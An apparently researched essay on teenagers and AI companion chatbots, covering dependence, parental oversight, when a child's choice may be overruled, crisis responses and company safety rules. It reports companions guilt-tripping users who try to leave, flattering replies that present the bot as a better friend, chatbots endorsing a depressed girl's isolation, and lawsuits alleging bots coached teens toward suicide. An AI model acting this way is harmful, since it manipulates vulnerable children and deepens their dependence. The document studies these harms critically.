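Some teenagers describe this pattern in their own lives. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts from the Reddit forum for Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. The posts were by users who gave their ages as 13 to 17. In 12% of the posts, they described using the characters to cope with stress or escape their problems. One wanted to stop relying on bots to feel better and go back to handling emotions alone. Another used the service occasionally at first, then every day as depression set in. That account doesn't show whether daily use deepened the depression or resulted from it.

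Sometimes a child needs comfort most. A girl who lies awake upset about a friend will find it harder to face that friend in the morning. A companion becomes a concern when it responds to every disappointment in the same way and never leaves the child to try what worked last time. A parent who has calmed a child through many bad nights would usually expect her to manage more of the next one alone. A companion could also leave more to the child over time, but its maker would have to design it to do so.

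### Pressing the child to stay

Suppose the boy types that he has to go to bed. A companion could reply, "Good luck with him tomorrow," or it could reply, "Already? I'll be here all alone." The second reply makes him feel responsible for something that cannot be lonely, and it uses guilt much as a psychologically controlling parent does. If he is still upset about his friend, that guilt would be harder to resist.

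The talking toys that discouraged testers from leaving are one example of such pressure. Users can also face it when they try to delete an account. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study in which Karen Shen and colleagues at the University of British Columbia analysed users' reports of losing control over their chatbot use. They argue that design is partly to blame, and Neuroscience News gives the example of "guilt-tripping" messages to users who try to delete their accounts. The reports came from people who already felt they had a problem, and not specifically from children. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 22% of adult chatbot users said they had felt manipulated, though not necessarily into staying.

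Teenagers can find it hard to leave a companion even if it never presses them to stay. Many of the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed describe teenagers' own attachment to their characters. Some missed the characters after deleting the app, felt they had abandoned them, or grieved when an update removed them. A polite goodbye from the companion would do little to ease that attachment. Removing a character overnight could also hurt the children who depend on it most, so makers have reason to withdraw such features gradually where safety allows.

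Those who did cut down had often noticed the harm themselves, become busier offline, or grown frustrated with new restrictions. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that designers make it easy to leave. Children also need somewhere else to spend their time, and a club or a friend's house may help more than a warning about screen time.

### Attachment, addiction or heavy use

The psychologist Mark Griffiths lists six signs of behavioural addiction. An activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, takes more and more time to satisfy them, leaves them distressed when they stop, conflicts with the rest of their life, and draws them back after they quit. Namvarpour and colleagues found all six in teenagers' posts. Conflict was the most common. In 19% of the posts, writers were frustrated with their own use, and in 13% they put Character.AI before everything else. About 5% described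 quitting and going back.

These figures don't show how common addiction is among teenagers who use companions. The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "attach", which favours accounts of obsession and attachment. A teenager who chats for an hour and then goes to football practice has no reason to post about it. The study is more useful for showing what loss of control is like for those who report it, including missed meals, skipped classes and unanswered messages from friends.

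Researchers often measure "AI dependence" with questionnaires adapted from social media or smartphone scales, or with new ones they make up, according to the review of mental-health harms. Some of these scales may therefore fail to distinguish a girl who cannot write an essay without AI from one who cannot get through an evening without her AI companion, though the two need different help. Dagnino, Fante and Passarelli (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, found six studies of psychological and emotional dependence, only one of which tested how adolescents' mental-health problems and AI dependence were linked over time. They call the field fragmented and ask for better scales and more experiments. It is therefore reasonable to say that some teenagers feel unable to stop, but too early to call heavy users addicts.

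### Does a companion take the place of friends?

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after going back to AI.

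For 84% of these people, the most frequent use of AI was getting things done, and few used it mainly for company. Without AI, some asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to the chatbot. Such requests can start conversations, and an always-available assistant removes the reason to make them. The loss might be larger for a teenager who takes personal problems to AI, because a question about a friendship can lead to a longer conversation than one about a spreadsheet. But the trial did not study children, who see other people at school every day whether or not they use AI.

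Talking to a chatbot may also reduce loneliness less than talking to a person. Antipov describes an experiment at the University of British Columbia in which conversations with peers reduced students' loneliness by about 9% and conversations with a chatbot by about 2%. The researchers could give these students a peer to talk to, but a child who has nobody would be choosing between a chatbot and no conversation at all.

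Gallup's figures give little sign that digital relationships have replaced in-person friendship for most young people. Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the survey, reports that only 4% had close digital ties without a friend they saw in person. This figure does not rule out friendships weakening gradually, since a child can keep a friend but confide in them less over time.

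### Rehearsal, isolation and a bridge to people

A companion can help a child prepare for a frightening conversation. A boy whose friend has shared his secret might type, "Why did you betray me?", see that it sounds like an accusation, and change it to "I found out that Sam knows. How did that happen?" He can also practise what to say if his friend gets angry. This works only if the companion plays the friend believably. If it apologises at once, it prepares him for an easier conversation than he is likely to have.

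In the Common Sense survey, 18% of teenagers said they used companions for conversation or social practice. People interviewed in studies covered by *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* also valued chatbots for practising conversation and for minor complaints. Neither source measured whether practice improved later conversations. Clark sees a risk for the children who seem to need practice most, because some of his patients with weak social skills become so absorbed in companions that they find it harder to use those skills with people. Maheux thinks the practice helps children only if they apply it in real life.

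The case for companions is strongest for children who have little other support. Four in ten American teenagers with a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental-health care, according to AJMC. Hopelab (2026), a youth mental-health organisation, interviewed 30 people aged 14 to 22 and found that some turned to AI before other people and some instead of them. *He made me feel less alone*, a study of 594 Israeli adolescents, takes its title from one account of such use. Some of the teenagers on the Character.AI forum had created a father figure because they had no supportive parent, though one also asked whether this was healthy.

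A well-made program can reduce symptoms, at least in adults. Horváth describes a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Among the 210 adult participants, those who used the chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. However, a waiting list is a weak comparison, and ordinary AI companions have not been through such a trial.

Several of the researchers interviewed in a JAMA article that Horváth summarises see chatbots as a possible bridge to human help for children. A child may find it easier to tell a machine something embarrassing first, and then use the same words to tell a doctor. Some pupils seem to want this. In chats described by EdSurge's *Students’ AI Chats Reveal Their Largest Stressors* (2025), conflicts with other people and how to reach out for support were among the topics pupils raised most often. Young Americans who had recently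 spoken to a doctor about their mental health also had almost twice the odds of using a chatbot for advice, so many of them use both.

Some children have no one to turn to when an AI companion suggests they seek support from other people. In the Gallup survey, young people without a trusted adult outside the family were more likely to have no close friendships of any kind, even after the researchers accounted for their relationship with their parents. Telling such a child to "talk to someone you trust" could remind her that she has nobody. A companion would help more by working out with her whom she could approach, such as a librarian or a football coach, and how she could start the conversation.

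Horváth suggests judging these conversations by what the child does afterwards. Suppose a 13-year-old quarrels with a parent, goes to his room and complains to a chatbot, which agrees that he has a right to be angry. The chatbot may have helped if he then goes back to sort things out, but if he stays in his room and the quarrel remains unsettled, talking to the chatbot has probably replaced the conversation he needed to have with his parent.

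### Three replies to one question

The 15-year-old writes that his closest friend passed on his secret, and asks whether he should end the friendship. A directive companion might reply:

"Yes, end it. Someone who gives away a secret will do it again. Tell him tonight, and block him if he argues."

This is clear and may be right, but the companion is predicting the behaviour of someone it knows only from a few angry lines. Blocking the friend would also stop the boy from hearing anything that might change his mind.

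A flattering companion might reply:

"You have every right to be furious. You've been an amazing friend, and he never deserved you. Whatever you decide will be the right choice. I'd never betray you like that, and I'm always here."

The reply appears to leave the decision to him, but offers nothing that would help him make it. The praise has no basis, since the companion has never seen him with his friend. The last sentence also presents the companion as a better friend, which gives him a reason to come back to it instead of talking to anyone else.

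The table explains an autonomy-supportive reply sentence by sentence.

| Sentence | What it does |
|---|---|
| "It hurts when someone you trust passes on something private." | Acknowledges the feeling without judging the friend, and without claiming that the companion feels it too |
| "I've only heard your side, and I don't know why he did it." | Tells him which information is missing, so that he does not take sympathy for agreement |
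| "You don't have to settle this tonight." | Moves the decision to a calmer moment, when adolescents tend to judge better |
| "You could end the friendship, stay friends but tell him less, or ask him what happened before you choose." | Gives him options he may not have thought of while angry |
| "Asking him first keeps the other two open." | Recommends a next step and gives a reason that he can check for himself |
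| "What would he have to say for you to trust him again?" | Asks for the one thing only he knows, which is what he expects from a friend |
| "I can help you plan how to start, and someone who knows you both could tell you if it sounds right." | Turns the chat into preparation for a real conversation and brings in another person |

The reply favours talking to the friend first, but the boy can see why and can disagree. If his friend has betrayed him four times already, he can say that he has heard enough explanations, and the companion should then help him end the friendship decently.

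Seven sentences may be too many for an upset teenager reading on a phone at midnight. A companion could send the first three, wait for his answer, and then offer the options. The content matters more than the order, but a list of options is likely to seem cold if the companion hasn't first shown that it understood him.

This reply draws on research about parents, which found that their wording had more effect on how adolescents expected to feel than on what they said they would do. The same may be true of a companion's wording. A trial could compare the three replies and check a week later whether each teenager had spoken to his friend and whether he still agreed with his decision.

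### When plain advice is better than another question

A companion that answers everything with a question can be as unhelpful as a tutor that does the same. A boy who asks for an opinion three times may reasonably conclude that the companion is avoiding the question, and he can easily find another chatbot that will tell him what to do.

How the companion should answer depends on what he says next.

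| What the boy says | What the companion should do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| He asks how to remove his friend from a group chat | Tell him | It is a fact, and finding it for himself would teach him little about friendship |
| He has compared the options and asks which one seems best | Give an opinion, the reasons for it and what would change it | He can accept or reject advice that comes with reasons |
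| He answers "I don't know" when asked what would restore his trust | Suggest two or three possibilities, such as an apology or an explanation | He cannot choose between answers he has not thought of |
| He is about to post his friend's secrets in revenge | Tell him not to, and explain why | It would hurt someone else, and he could not take it back |
| His friend has threatened him | Tell him to speak to an adult, before asking how he feels | His safety comes before practice at deciding |
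| He is not sure he wants the friendship back | Ask another question | No advice can settle what he wants |

How much harm a mistake could do and whether it can be undone matter more here than the boy's age. He can recover from a clumsy apology and learn from it, but he cannot take back a secret once 200 classmates have read it. Thoughts of suicide need a different kind of response, one that does not leave him alone with a chatbot.

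Once the boy has decided to speak to his friend after school, the companion should let the conversation end. If he comes back next month with another quarrel, it could begin by asking what he tried last time and how it went. The companion can use its long memory to help him by offering less advice each time he shows that he can work out more for himself.

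## When a child's choice should be overruled, and by whom

A companion can urge a 15-year-old not to post his friend's secrets, but he may post them anyway. A parent who took his phone away to stop him would be protecting the friend, whereas *paternalism* means overriding someone's wishes for that person's own good, as when a mother throws out her daughter's diet pills. An AI system has fewer ways to intervene than a mother. It can refuse to help, though the girl can still look elsewhere, or it can tell someone, which she cannot undo.

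### Immature judgement

Adults usually justify overruling children by pointing to their poor judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, children are generally less able than adults to organize information, keep their beliefs and wishes stable, and foresee the consequences of a choice. The philosopher Tamar Schapiro argues further that a child cannot yet truly choose, because she has no settled will with which to rank her desires. That may describe a toddler, but it hardly fits a 15-year-old, who reasons about as well as an adult when calm.

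In the 1970s and 1980s, writers known as liberationists demanded adult rights for children. They pointed out that adults also misread their options and follow the crowd, yet keep the right to choose. They added that if teenagers lack experience because adults decide everything for them, more control prolongs their inexperience.

The first point proves little. The law needs an age cutoff even though some 17-year-olds choose better than some adults, because testing everyone's competence would be a huge task, open to bias and corruption. The second point is stronger, because each time an adult overrules a child, the child loses some practice at choosing. That is a good reason to let children make mistakes that won't do them serious harm.

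Howard Cohen, a liberationist, suggested that children could borrow judgement from an adviser. The encyclopedia objects that if a child has to follow the advice, the adviser has taken over the choice, and if she may reject it, she needs the judgement she was supposed to borrow. An AI system is such an adviser, but the objection does not apply to some choices. A girl may not know that a diet pill can strain her heart, but understand the danger once someone explains it and be able to judge for herself. The objection holds when she lacks self-control or cannot imagine what a loss would mean to her, since no adviser can supply self-control or that kind of imagination in a message.

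### Harm that lasts

The law lets an adult take up a sport that might cripple him. Children have less freedom to make choices that limit their later lives, partly because what happens in childhood can shape a whole life and is hard to reverse. A bad haircut grows out, but months of near-starvation at 14 can permanently weaken a girl's bones.

Refusing can be irreversible too. A boy whose parents keep him home from a school trip cannot go on it as an adult, and a gifted violinist who starts at 20 has lost years she cannot get back. Whoever overrules a child must therefore weigh what the child would lose by being refused. A permanent loss justifies force only if it is also grave and reasonably likely, so the chance that a child might regret a choice is not enough reason to forbid it.

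### The open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future". A small child cannot yet use some of the rights adults hold, such as choosing a religion or a job, but Feinberg thought others must keep them in trust for her. Someone who cut off a baby's legs would violate her right to walk down the street long before she could walk. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) points out that the trustee guards these rights partly against the child herself. On this view, a 14-year-old who wants to drop out of school would be giving away options that belong to the adult she will become.

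The philosopher Joseph Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child’s Right to an Open Future* (2014), sets out the argument in steps:

1. Adults' rights protect certain choices.
2. Nobody else may make a protected choice for someone without a very strong reason.
3. A child will have these rights as an adult.
4. So nobody else may make those choices for her when she is an adult.
5. So nobody else may make them for her now.

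Millum accepts the first four steps but sees no way to derive the fifth from the fourth. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend his pen, Bailu may take it, even if Amitabh would refuse tomorrow. A baby has made no such decision to respect.

Feinberg also wrote of sending children into adulthood "with as many open opportunities as possible". Taken literally, this would mean that ordinary parents wrong their children. Millum imagines a sect that admits only people baptised as babies. If a father turns down a free baptism for his baby daughter, she can never join, but he has hardly violated her rights.

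Defenders of a child's right to an open future can retreat to a milder claim, that a child should reach adulthood with a reasonable range of good options. In *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) finds this plausible, but something else must then determine which options matter. The paper concludes that any justified claim made in the name of this right rests on the child's interests or on other, less disputed rights. The designer of an AI system therefore has more to work with if told to protect a child's health, schooling and ability to think for herself, all of which can be checked, than if told to keep her options open.

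### The child's present interests

Children's present interests also matter. A child with a terminal illness has no adult future to protect, but her pain still matters, and so does her wish to spend the afternoon outdoors. Millum discusses a child who wants to go to church although her parents are atheists. Some philosophers say her parents should let her go to keep her future open. Millum thinks it is reason enough that she wants to go and can partly think for herself.

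A child's present interests include sleep, friends and not being in pain, as well as what she wants today. The objection that children's wants change by the week, while the consequences of their choices may last for decades, therefore applies to only part of those interests. Respecting a child's wishes means that an adult needs a reason to override them, and a serious danger to the child's health is such a reason.

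Article 5 of the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) requires states to respect parents' duty to guide a child in using her rights, "in a manner consistent with the evolving capacities of the child". As she becomes more capable, parents should direct her less. UNICEF's *Growing with Rights* (2026) adds that thinking, emotional control and moral understanding develop at different speeds, so age alone never adequately measures what a child can do, though some laws still need a fixed age.

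Somebody has to assess a child's "evolving capacities", and a father who dislikes his son's decision can always say that the boy isn't mature enough. A British case partly resolves this problem. In the 1980s Victoria Gillick went to court because her health authority had told doctors that they could give girls under 16 contraception without their parents' consent. She lost, and Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide gives way once the child understands enough about the matter.

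The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides this understanding into knowing the facts, seeing what follows from acting or not acting, and appreciating what those consequences would mean in one's own life. An adult must assess whether a child understands a choice separately from whether the choice is good, since sensible adults sometimes choose foolishly. A choice's seriousness is also different from its complexity. Picking five courses from a long menu is more complicated than accepting or refusing a life-saving operation, but it matters far less.

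The ruling can be read to mean that a child's view becomes decisive once she passes a threshold, or that it gains weight gradually. The gradual reading suits everyday guidance, because a parent can give a child a little more say each year. But a system either reveals a child's secret or keeps it, so any system that might reveal one needs a threshold, which its makers should state in advance.

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form a view the right to express it in matters that affect them, and requires adults to give that view due weight. Adults still decide, so they may listen only for show. They have reason to listen seriously, though, because a child often knows things they do not, and some philosophers think she deserves a hearing even when it will not change the decision. An AI system that means to refuse a child's request can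 still ask why she made it, because her answer sometimes shows that she needs different help.

### Personal, safety and moral choices

The psychologist Judith Smetana has studied which decisions teenagers and parents think parents may control. Researchers in her field distinguish *moral* matters, which affect other people's welfare, from *prudential* matters, which affect the child's own safety, and *personal* matters, which are the child's own business. According to the University of Rochester, where Smetana works, teenagers generally accept that parents have authority over hitting, teasing and illegal drugs, whether or not they obey. But they strongly resist parental control in other areas, as when one told her, "My room is my business; if you don't like it, shut the door."

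Many arguments between parents and children are about whether a matter is personal, meaning the child's own to decide. A mother may want the plates under her son's bed removed because they are mouldy, while he considers her request an intrusion. *Adolescents' and parents' changing conceptions of parental authority* (Smetana, Crean and Campione-Barr, 2005) reports that both generations consider parents' control over some parts of a teenager's life legitimate, but disagree about how much freedom teenagers should have. *Moral Judgment Among Chinese Urban and Rural Students* (2025) lists friends and entertainment among personal matters, and describes how young people come to consider more matters personal between late primary school and high school.

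The table applies these categories to five common choices. The research directly supports treating the choice of friends as personal and drug use as a matter of safety. The other rows and the last column are inferences.

| Choice | Kind of matter | What would change it | What an AI system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | Personal | A school rule, or a mountain walk in canvas shoes | Give an opinion if she asks for one |
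| Friends | Personal to the teenager, though parents may see a danger | Threats, or a "friend" of 30 | Help him think, and bring in an adult if he is in danger |
| Bedtime | Disputed, since he sees his evening and his parents see his health | Falling asleep in class | Explain what sleep does, and stop prolonging the chat |
| Dieting | Looks personal, because it is her body | Skipped meals, fainting, rapid weight loss | Help with ordinary healthy eating, and refuse to plan starvation |
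| Drugs | Safety | Someone has already taken something | Advise against it plainly, and give emergency information at once |

These categories describe what people accept, and people can be wrong. A teenager may sincerely regard starving herself as nobody else's business. A helper can still use the categories to predict where a teenager is likely to resent interference and where she will probably understand the reason for it.

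### Monitoring and what children tell their parents

Parents cannot supervise a teenager all day, so they depend on what their teenager tells them. For *Disclosure and Secrecy in Adolescent-Parent Relationships*, Smetana, Metzger and colleagues (2006) surveyed adolescents and one parent of each. Beliefs about whether adolescents should tell their parents something were associated with whether they did, and adolescents told their parents more when the relationship was good.

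What children hide depends on the subject. The Hospitalist reports that a researcher named Laird asked children what they would tell their parents in various situations. Preteens most often said they would tell everything about visiting a friend's house with no adult there. Adolescents were most likely to hide the truth or lie after watching or listening to something their parents had forbidden, and were most secretive about personal matters such as dating. Laird thinks adolescents may choose what to reveal to gain freedom. Some would give information only if asked, which suggests that parents' questions are more useful than earlier studies implied.

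The forbidden music suggests that a restriction can backfire by giving a child a reason to lie. Secretive children could also provoke more bans. Neither survey randomly assigned families to stricter rules, so neither can show that restriction causes secrecy. Research on reactance also suggests that restriction can backfire, since adolescents who felt controlled tended to defy their parents. How a parent explains a ban seems to matter more than how much the parent forbids.

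The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021), which explains how the Convention applies online, warns that monitoring software may stop a child from reaching a helpline or searching for sensitive information. It says that nobody should monitor children routinely, indiscriminately or without their knowledge, and that parents' checks should be proportionate and fit what the child can handle. The committee consulted 709 children in 28 countries, some of whom wanted more support online, especially where their parents seemed punitive or too restrictive. The committee's rules are legal principles, and it did not test whether children are safer in families that follow them.

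How closely a parent should supervise depends on the child's age and the subject. One Chinese parent interviewed by Xie and colleagues said they supervised all of their child's use of AI, and the parents in the study expected to loosen their control as their children grew up. Sitting beside a nine-year-old who is asking a chatbot about fractions is ordinary teaching, but reading a 15-year-old's messages about his friend is closer to reading his diary. As a middle course, a parent could see how long the teenager uses the system and receive a warning about serious danger, without seeing what he wrote about anything else.

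Secret monitoring carries a particular risk with companions. Most young Americans who had asked chatbots for mental-health advice had told nobody. A teenager who finds out that a chatbot has been passing his messages to his parents may stop confiding in it and still not confide in them. Makers don't need to wait for a trial to prove this before taking the simple precaution of telling teenagers who can see what.

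### Child, parent, school and company

Four parties can claim a say in what an AI system does for a child.

| Who | Basis of the claim | Weakness of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Child | It is her life, and she knows things about it that nobody else does | She may not grasp a distant or unfamiliar harm |
| Parent | A duty to care for her, and years of knowing her | May confuse his own wishes with her interests, or be the danger |
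| School | Responsibility for pupils' learning and safety, with staff who can act | Sees part of her life, and also marks and disciplines her |
| Company | Control over what its own product does | Has no family tie or teaching role, and may profit from use |

A company's claim to overrule a child is weakest in matters of the child's private life. Jun Zhao observes in *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence* that large platforms still make money from children's attention and long use, with only limited safeguards. A company that makes money this way is a poor judge of whether a lonely girl should chat for another hour. The same company may also intervene too readily if it fears a lawsuit. It may report every gloomy message to a parent because a false alarm does the company little harm, even if it seriously harms the girl.

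A company needs no authority over a child to refuse to harm her. A shopkeeper can decline to sell a 12-year-old a knife without having a parent's authority. Similarly, a company can make its system refuse to write a starvation diet. Contacting her family is a much larger step, because the company is then intervening in her life rather than just limiting its own part in it. It should do so only if she is in serious danger and knew beforehand that it could happen.

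The UN committee asks states to ensure that nobody uses automated systems to influence children's behaviour or emotions. This is better read as a ban on hidden influence that serves somebody else, such as a chatbot making a child feel guilty so that she doesn't log off. Read literally, it would also forbid the chatbot from comforting her when she cries or encouraging her to finish her homework.

Zhao is equally worried about protection that leaves children with no say, and wants ways of seeking help that are visible, voluntary and adjustable. A system that followed this approach could let a 13-year-old choose, while she is calm, which adult it should contact in an emergency. She might pick an aunt over her father. If she picked another 13-year-old, the system would have to explain why the contact must be an adult.

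**Families with different values.** Families disagree about religion, dating and obedience, and a company that treats its own outlook as neutral will overrule many of them. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school earlier than the law allowed, to preserve their community. The case prompted Feinberg to write about open futures. The philosopher Matthew Clayton argues that parents should not enrol their children in any general doctrine about how to live. Critics reply that this would condemn most conscientious parents, and that children pick up values by sharing their parents' lives.

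Whether or not parents may steer their children toward their own views, a company has less excuse for doing so, because it does not share a life with the children and speaks to millions at once. If a Muslim girl asks about fasting in Ramadan, the system can explain what her tradition teaches, who is exempt and how to stay well, without trying to talk her into or out of it. The system should respect her family's values unless they endanger her or her parents would keep her from finding out that she is in danger.

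For young children, AI can support the parents. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *PACEE*, interviewed five parents of children aged three to six, and all five parents wanted to keep the lead in guiding their children's emotions. The researchers built an assistant that suggests what the parent could say. They report that 16 families had deeper conversations about feelings when using it than when using an ordinary chatbot. This approach respects a parent's role with a four-year-old, but would suit a 15-year-old badly if he wanted to think something over before his parents heard about it.

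Telling the parents is dangerous when a parent is the threat. The committee says that privacy may be vital to children in such homes, and that online counselling services should not need a parent's consent before helping them. Technology can also reveal a child's location to an abuser. So a system should find out whether home is safe before it sends the child there or contacts anyone who lives there. A boy who writes "Dad will kill me" about a broken window is probably exaggerating, but a companion can ask, "Are you scared he'll hurt you?" If the boy says yes, it can help him reach a teacher, a relative he trusts or a child helpline.

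### Recognising a teenager in danger

A teenager in danger may never mention suicide, so a system that reacts only to certain words would miss some warnings. Andrew Clark tested chatbots with a fictional depressed girl who planned to spend a month alone. Most of them supported her plan, though a depressed teenager who withdraws from everybody needs someone to notice.

Clark's test does not measure how today's leading models respond to a direct statement of suicidal intent. A good test of that would use both plain statements and hints. It would check whether the system asks about immediate danger, refuses to give dangerous help and connects the teenager with a person. It would also continue for many messages, because a system that gives a helpline number in its first reply may go back to agreeing with the teenager by its thirtieth reply.

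Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when few users are in danger:

share of alerts that are correct = correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + false alarms)

Suppose that 50 of 10,000 teenage users are in immediate danger, and that a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would raise 45 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 31% of its alerts would be correct, and it would miss five teenagers in danger. This problem arises whenever the danger is rare.

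The more harm a response could do, the more certain the system should therefore have to be. Asking "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" carries little risk, and the system should ask it at the first serious sign. A message to a parent can expose a secret or start a violent row, so a trained person should normally check the conversation first. But if a teenager says he has already taken an overdose, waiting for that check is more dangerous than sending the message without it. Xie and colleagues mention that OpenAI had promised parents real-time alerts about a child's distress. Such alerts could save a life in one family and put a child at risk in another, so who receives them matters as much as how accurately the system detects distress.

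### A secret about a crush

A 13-year-old boy tells a companion that he likes a girl in his class, and adds, "Don't tell my mum." The companion should tell nobody. A crush is a personal matter, it endangers no one, and it is the kind of thing adolescents most want to keep to themselves. It might say:

"When you like someone, it can be hard to think about anything else. You can decide who to tell, and I won't tell your mum. But the company that runs this app stores our chats, so you may want to leave out her name."

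The last sentence matters because the company may still be able to read chats that his mother can't. The promise also has to be true, so if his mother's settings let her read the chats, the companion should tell him before he says any more.

His mother could object that she would like to help him through his first heartbreak. She can still ask him about it, and he may tell her. The companion should not press him to tell her, since he has done nothing he needs to confess.

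Some details would change the answer. If the "girl" is someone he has met only online who keeps asking for photos, he may be talking to an adult who is exploiting him. The companion should tell him to stop replying, keep the messages and show them to a safe adult. If he likes another boy and fears his parents' reaction, secrecy becomes more important, because even a weekly summary that listed "relationships" as a topic could lead his parents to ask questions he can't safely answer.

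### A plan for extreme dieting

A 14-year-old girl asks for a plan to eat almost nothing for the three weeks before a beach holiday. The system should refuse to write the plan or to give her tips for ignoring hunger or hiding it from her family. She may know exactly how many calories an apple contains without appreciating what weeks of starvation could do to her, in which case she would not understand what is involved, as Lord Scarman's standard requires. Hunger can also make it harder for her to think clearly about stopping.

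If the system only refuses, she can get a plan from another chatbot within a minute. It should keep talking to her:

"I won't help you eat that little, because it could make you seriously ill. I'd still like to hear what's making the holiday feel so hard. Have you already been skipping meals or feeling faint?"

If she has only had the idea, the system should not contact anyone without telling her. It should encourage her to talk to a parent, a school nurse or a doctor, and offer to help her word the first sentence. She still chooses whom to tell and how. If her mother is the one who keeps commenting on her weight, the nurse is the better choice.

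If a child says that she has fainted, has chest pain or has stopped eating, she needs medical care that day, and the system should tell her so plainly. If she refuses, and the company has trained staff who can reach a safe adult, they should tell her before they contact that person. Saying "I'm worried enough about the fainting that an adult needs to know today. Who would you want it to be?" overrules her refusal of help but still gives her a say in who provides it.

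### A statement of suicidal intent

Late one evening a 15-year-old writes that he is going to kill himself tonight. Every argument for overruling him applies at once. Death would end all of his present and future interests, and a wish that feels permanent at midnight may pass if someone keeps him safe. The system should drop whatever else they were discussing, give no information about methods, and use short sentences:

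"I'm really glad you told me. This is an emergency, and you shouldn't be alone with it. Have you already done anything to hurt yourself? Please go to an adult you feel safe with now, and move away from anything you could use. If you've hurt yourself or might do it any minute, call emergency services."

It should also give the number of a local crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, and offer him a message to send if he cannot speak: "I'm not safe tonight. Please come and stay with me." Asking directly about suicide is standard practice among clinicians, and research has not found that asking gives people the idea.

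When a child is in danger, someone has to be told, even if the child objects. A parent is usually the quickest person to reach, but if the child has said that he is afraid of that parent, the person told should be another adult who can get to him, or the emergency services. If the company has trained staff who can make contact, they should act at once, and the system should tell the child what they are doing. The child may choose which safe adult comes, as long as one does.

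Many systems cannot contact anyone. Such a system has to tell the child, "I can't call for help from here, so I need you to do it now." Otherwise the child may put down the phone believing that somebody is on the way.

Some teenagers will hide suicidal thoughts if they expect a chatbot to report them. This is the best argument for keeping the threshold for reporting high and for explaining it when they first open the app: "I keep most things private from your family, but if your life is in danger I'll try to get a person to help you." A teenager who has read this may still stay silent. But a system that promised complete secrecy would have to either break that promise when they most needed to trust it or leave them without help.

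The system should keep encouraging him until he says someone is with him, and then leave the conversation to that person. When he next opens the app, it should ask whether he is safe now and who is helping him before returning to his homework.

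## Rules written by companies and governments

An AI companion may promise a 15-year-old privacy unless his life is in danger. It can keep that promise only if its maker has already decided what counts as danger and whom to tell. Companies now publish such rules for teenagers, and some governments require a few of them. Many of these rules followed lawsuits by bereaved parents.

In 2024 a Florida mother sued Google and the chatbot maker Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, she alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had pulled him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. Both companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Several families have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *OpenAI vows to put teen safety first on ChatGPT* reports allegations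 that the chatbot coached teenagers to take their own lives or failed to respond properly when they said they were suicidal. OpenAI has denied the allegations in the case over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. The suits concern individual deaths, so even a verdict would not show how often chatbots contribute to suicide. eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* links OpenAI's new rules for teenagers to pressure from the suits.

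### OpenAI's Under-18 Principles

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sums up in four commitments:

1. Put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals.
2. Promote real-world support by encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources.
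3. Treat teenagers like teenagers, without talking down to them or treating them as adults.
4. Be transparent by setting clear expectations.

The first commitment differs most from how adults are treated. OpenAI's *Model Spec* says the company aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible, and it lets users change many defaults just by asking. But OpenAI can switch on the Under-18 Principles for a conversation at a level of authority that users and outside developers cannot override, so a 14-year-old can't cancel them by insisting that she is mature for her age.

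Suppose the 15-year-old writes, the night after the quarrel, "You're my only real friend now. Pretend to be him and I'll punch you." With an adult, the model could treat this as a piece of fiction and play along. For a minor, the current spec rules out first-person violent roleplay, even if it is not graphic, and tells the model to take care not to call itself the user's friend. A reply that followed the principles might be:

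"I won't act out a fight, but I could play him while you practise what to say tomorrow. I'm an AI, so I can't be a friend to you the way a person can. Is there anyone at school you'd want to tell about this?"

The reply keeps the rehearsal, which is the useful part of his request, and directs him towards a person. Much of it would also count as autonomy support, since it gives a reason and leaves him a choice. Putting safety first is harder to reconcile with the evidence on practice. The principle gives safety priority when it conflicts with another goal, but doesn't define how small a risk has to be before a teenager may take it and learn from it.

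In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company's updated Model Spec tells the chatbot to avoid romantic language, not to foster emotional dependence, and never to suggest that it is conscious or feels anything. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says OpenAI's models do not yet fully match the spec, which usually describes behaviour the company hopes to reach within about three months.

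### Testing the principles

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such principles change what chatbots do. Twelve clinicians helped design the study, which covered 106 situations, such as a teenager hinting at suicide or asking for a diagnosis. An AI model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots from several companies. In half of the conversations, the researchers gave the chatbot an extra instruction that was based on OpenAI's principles and stated that the user was 13 to 17. Another AI model judged the replies against 22 safety criteria.

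| What the chatbot failed at | Failure rate without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria together | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Avoiding emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
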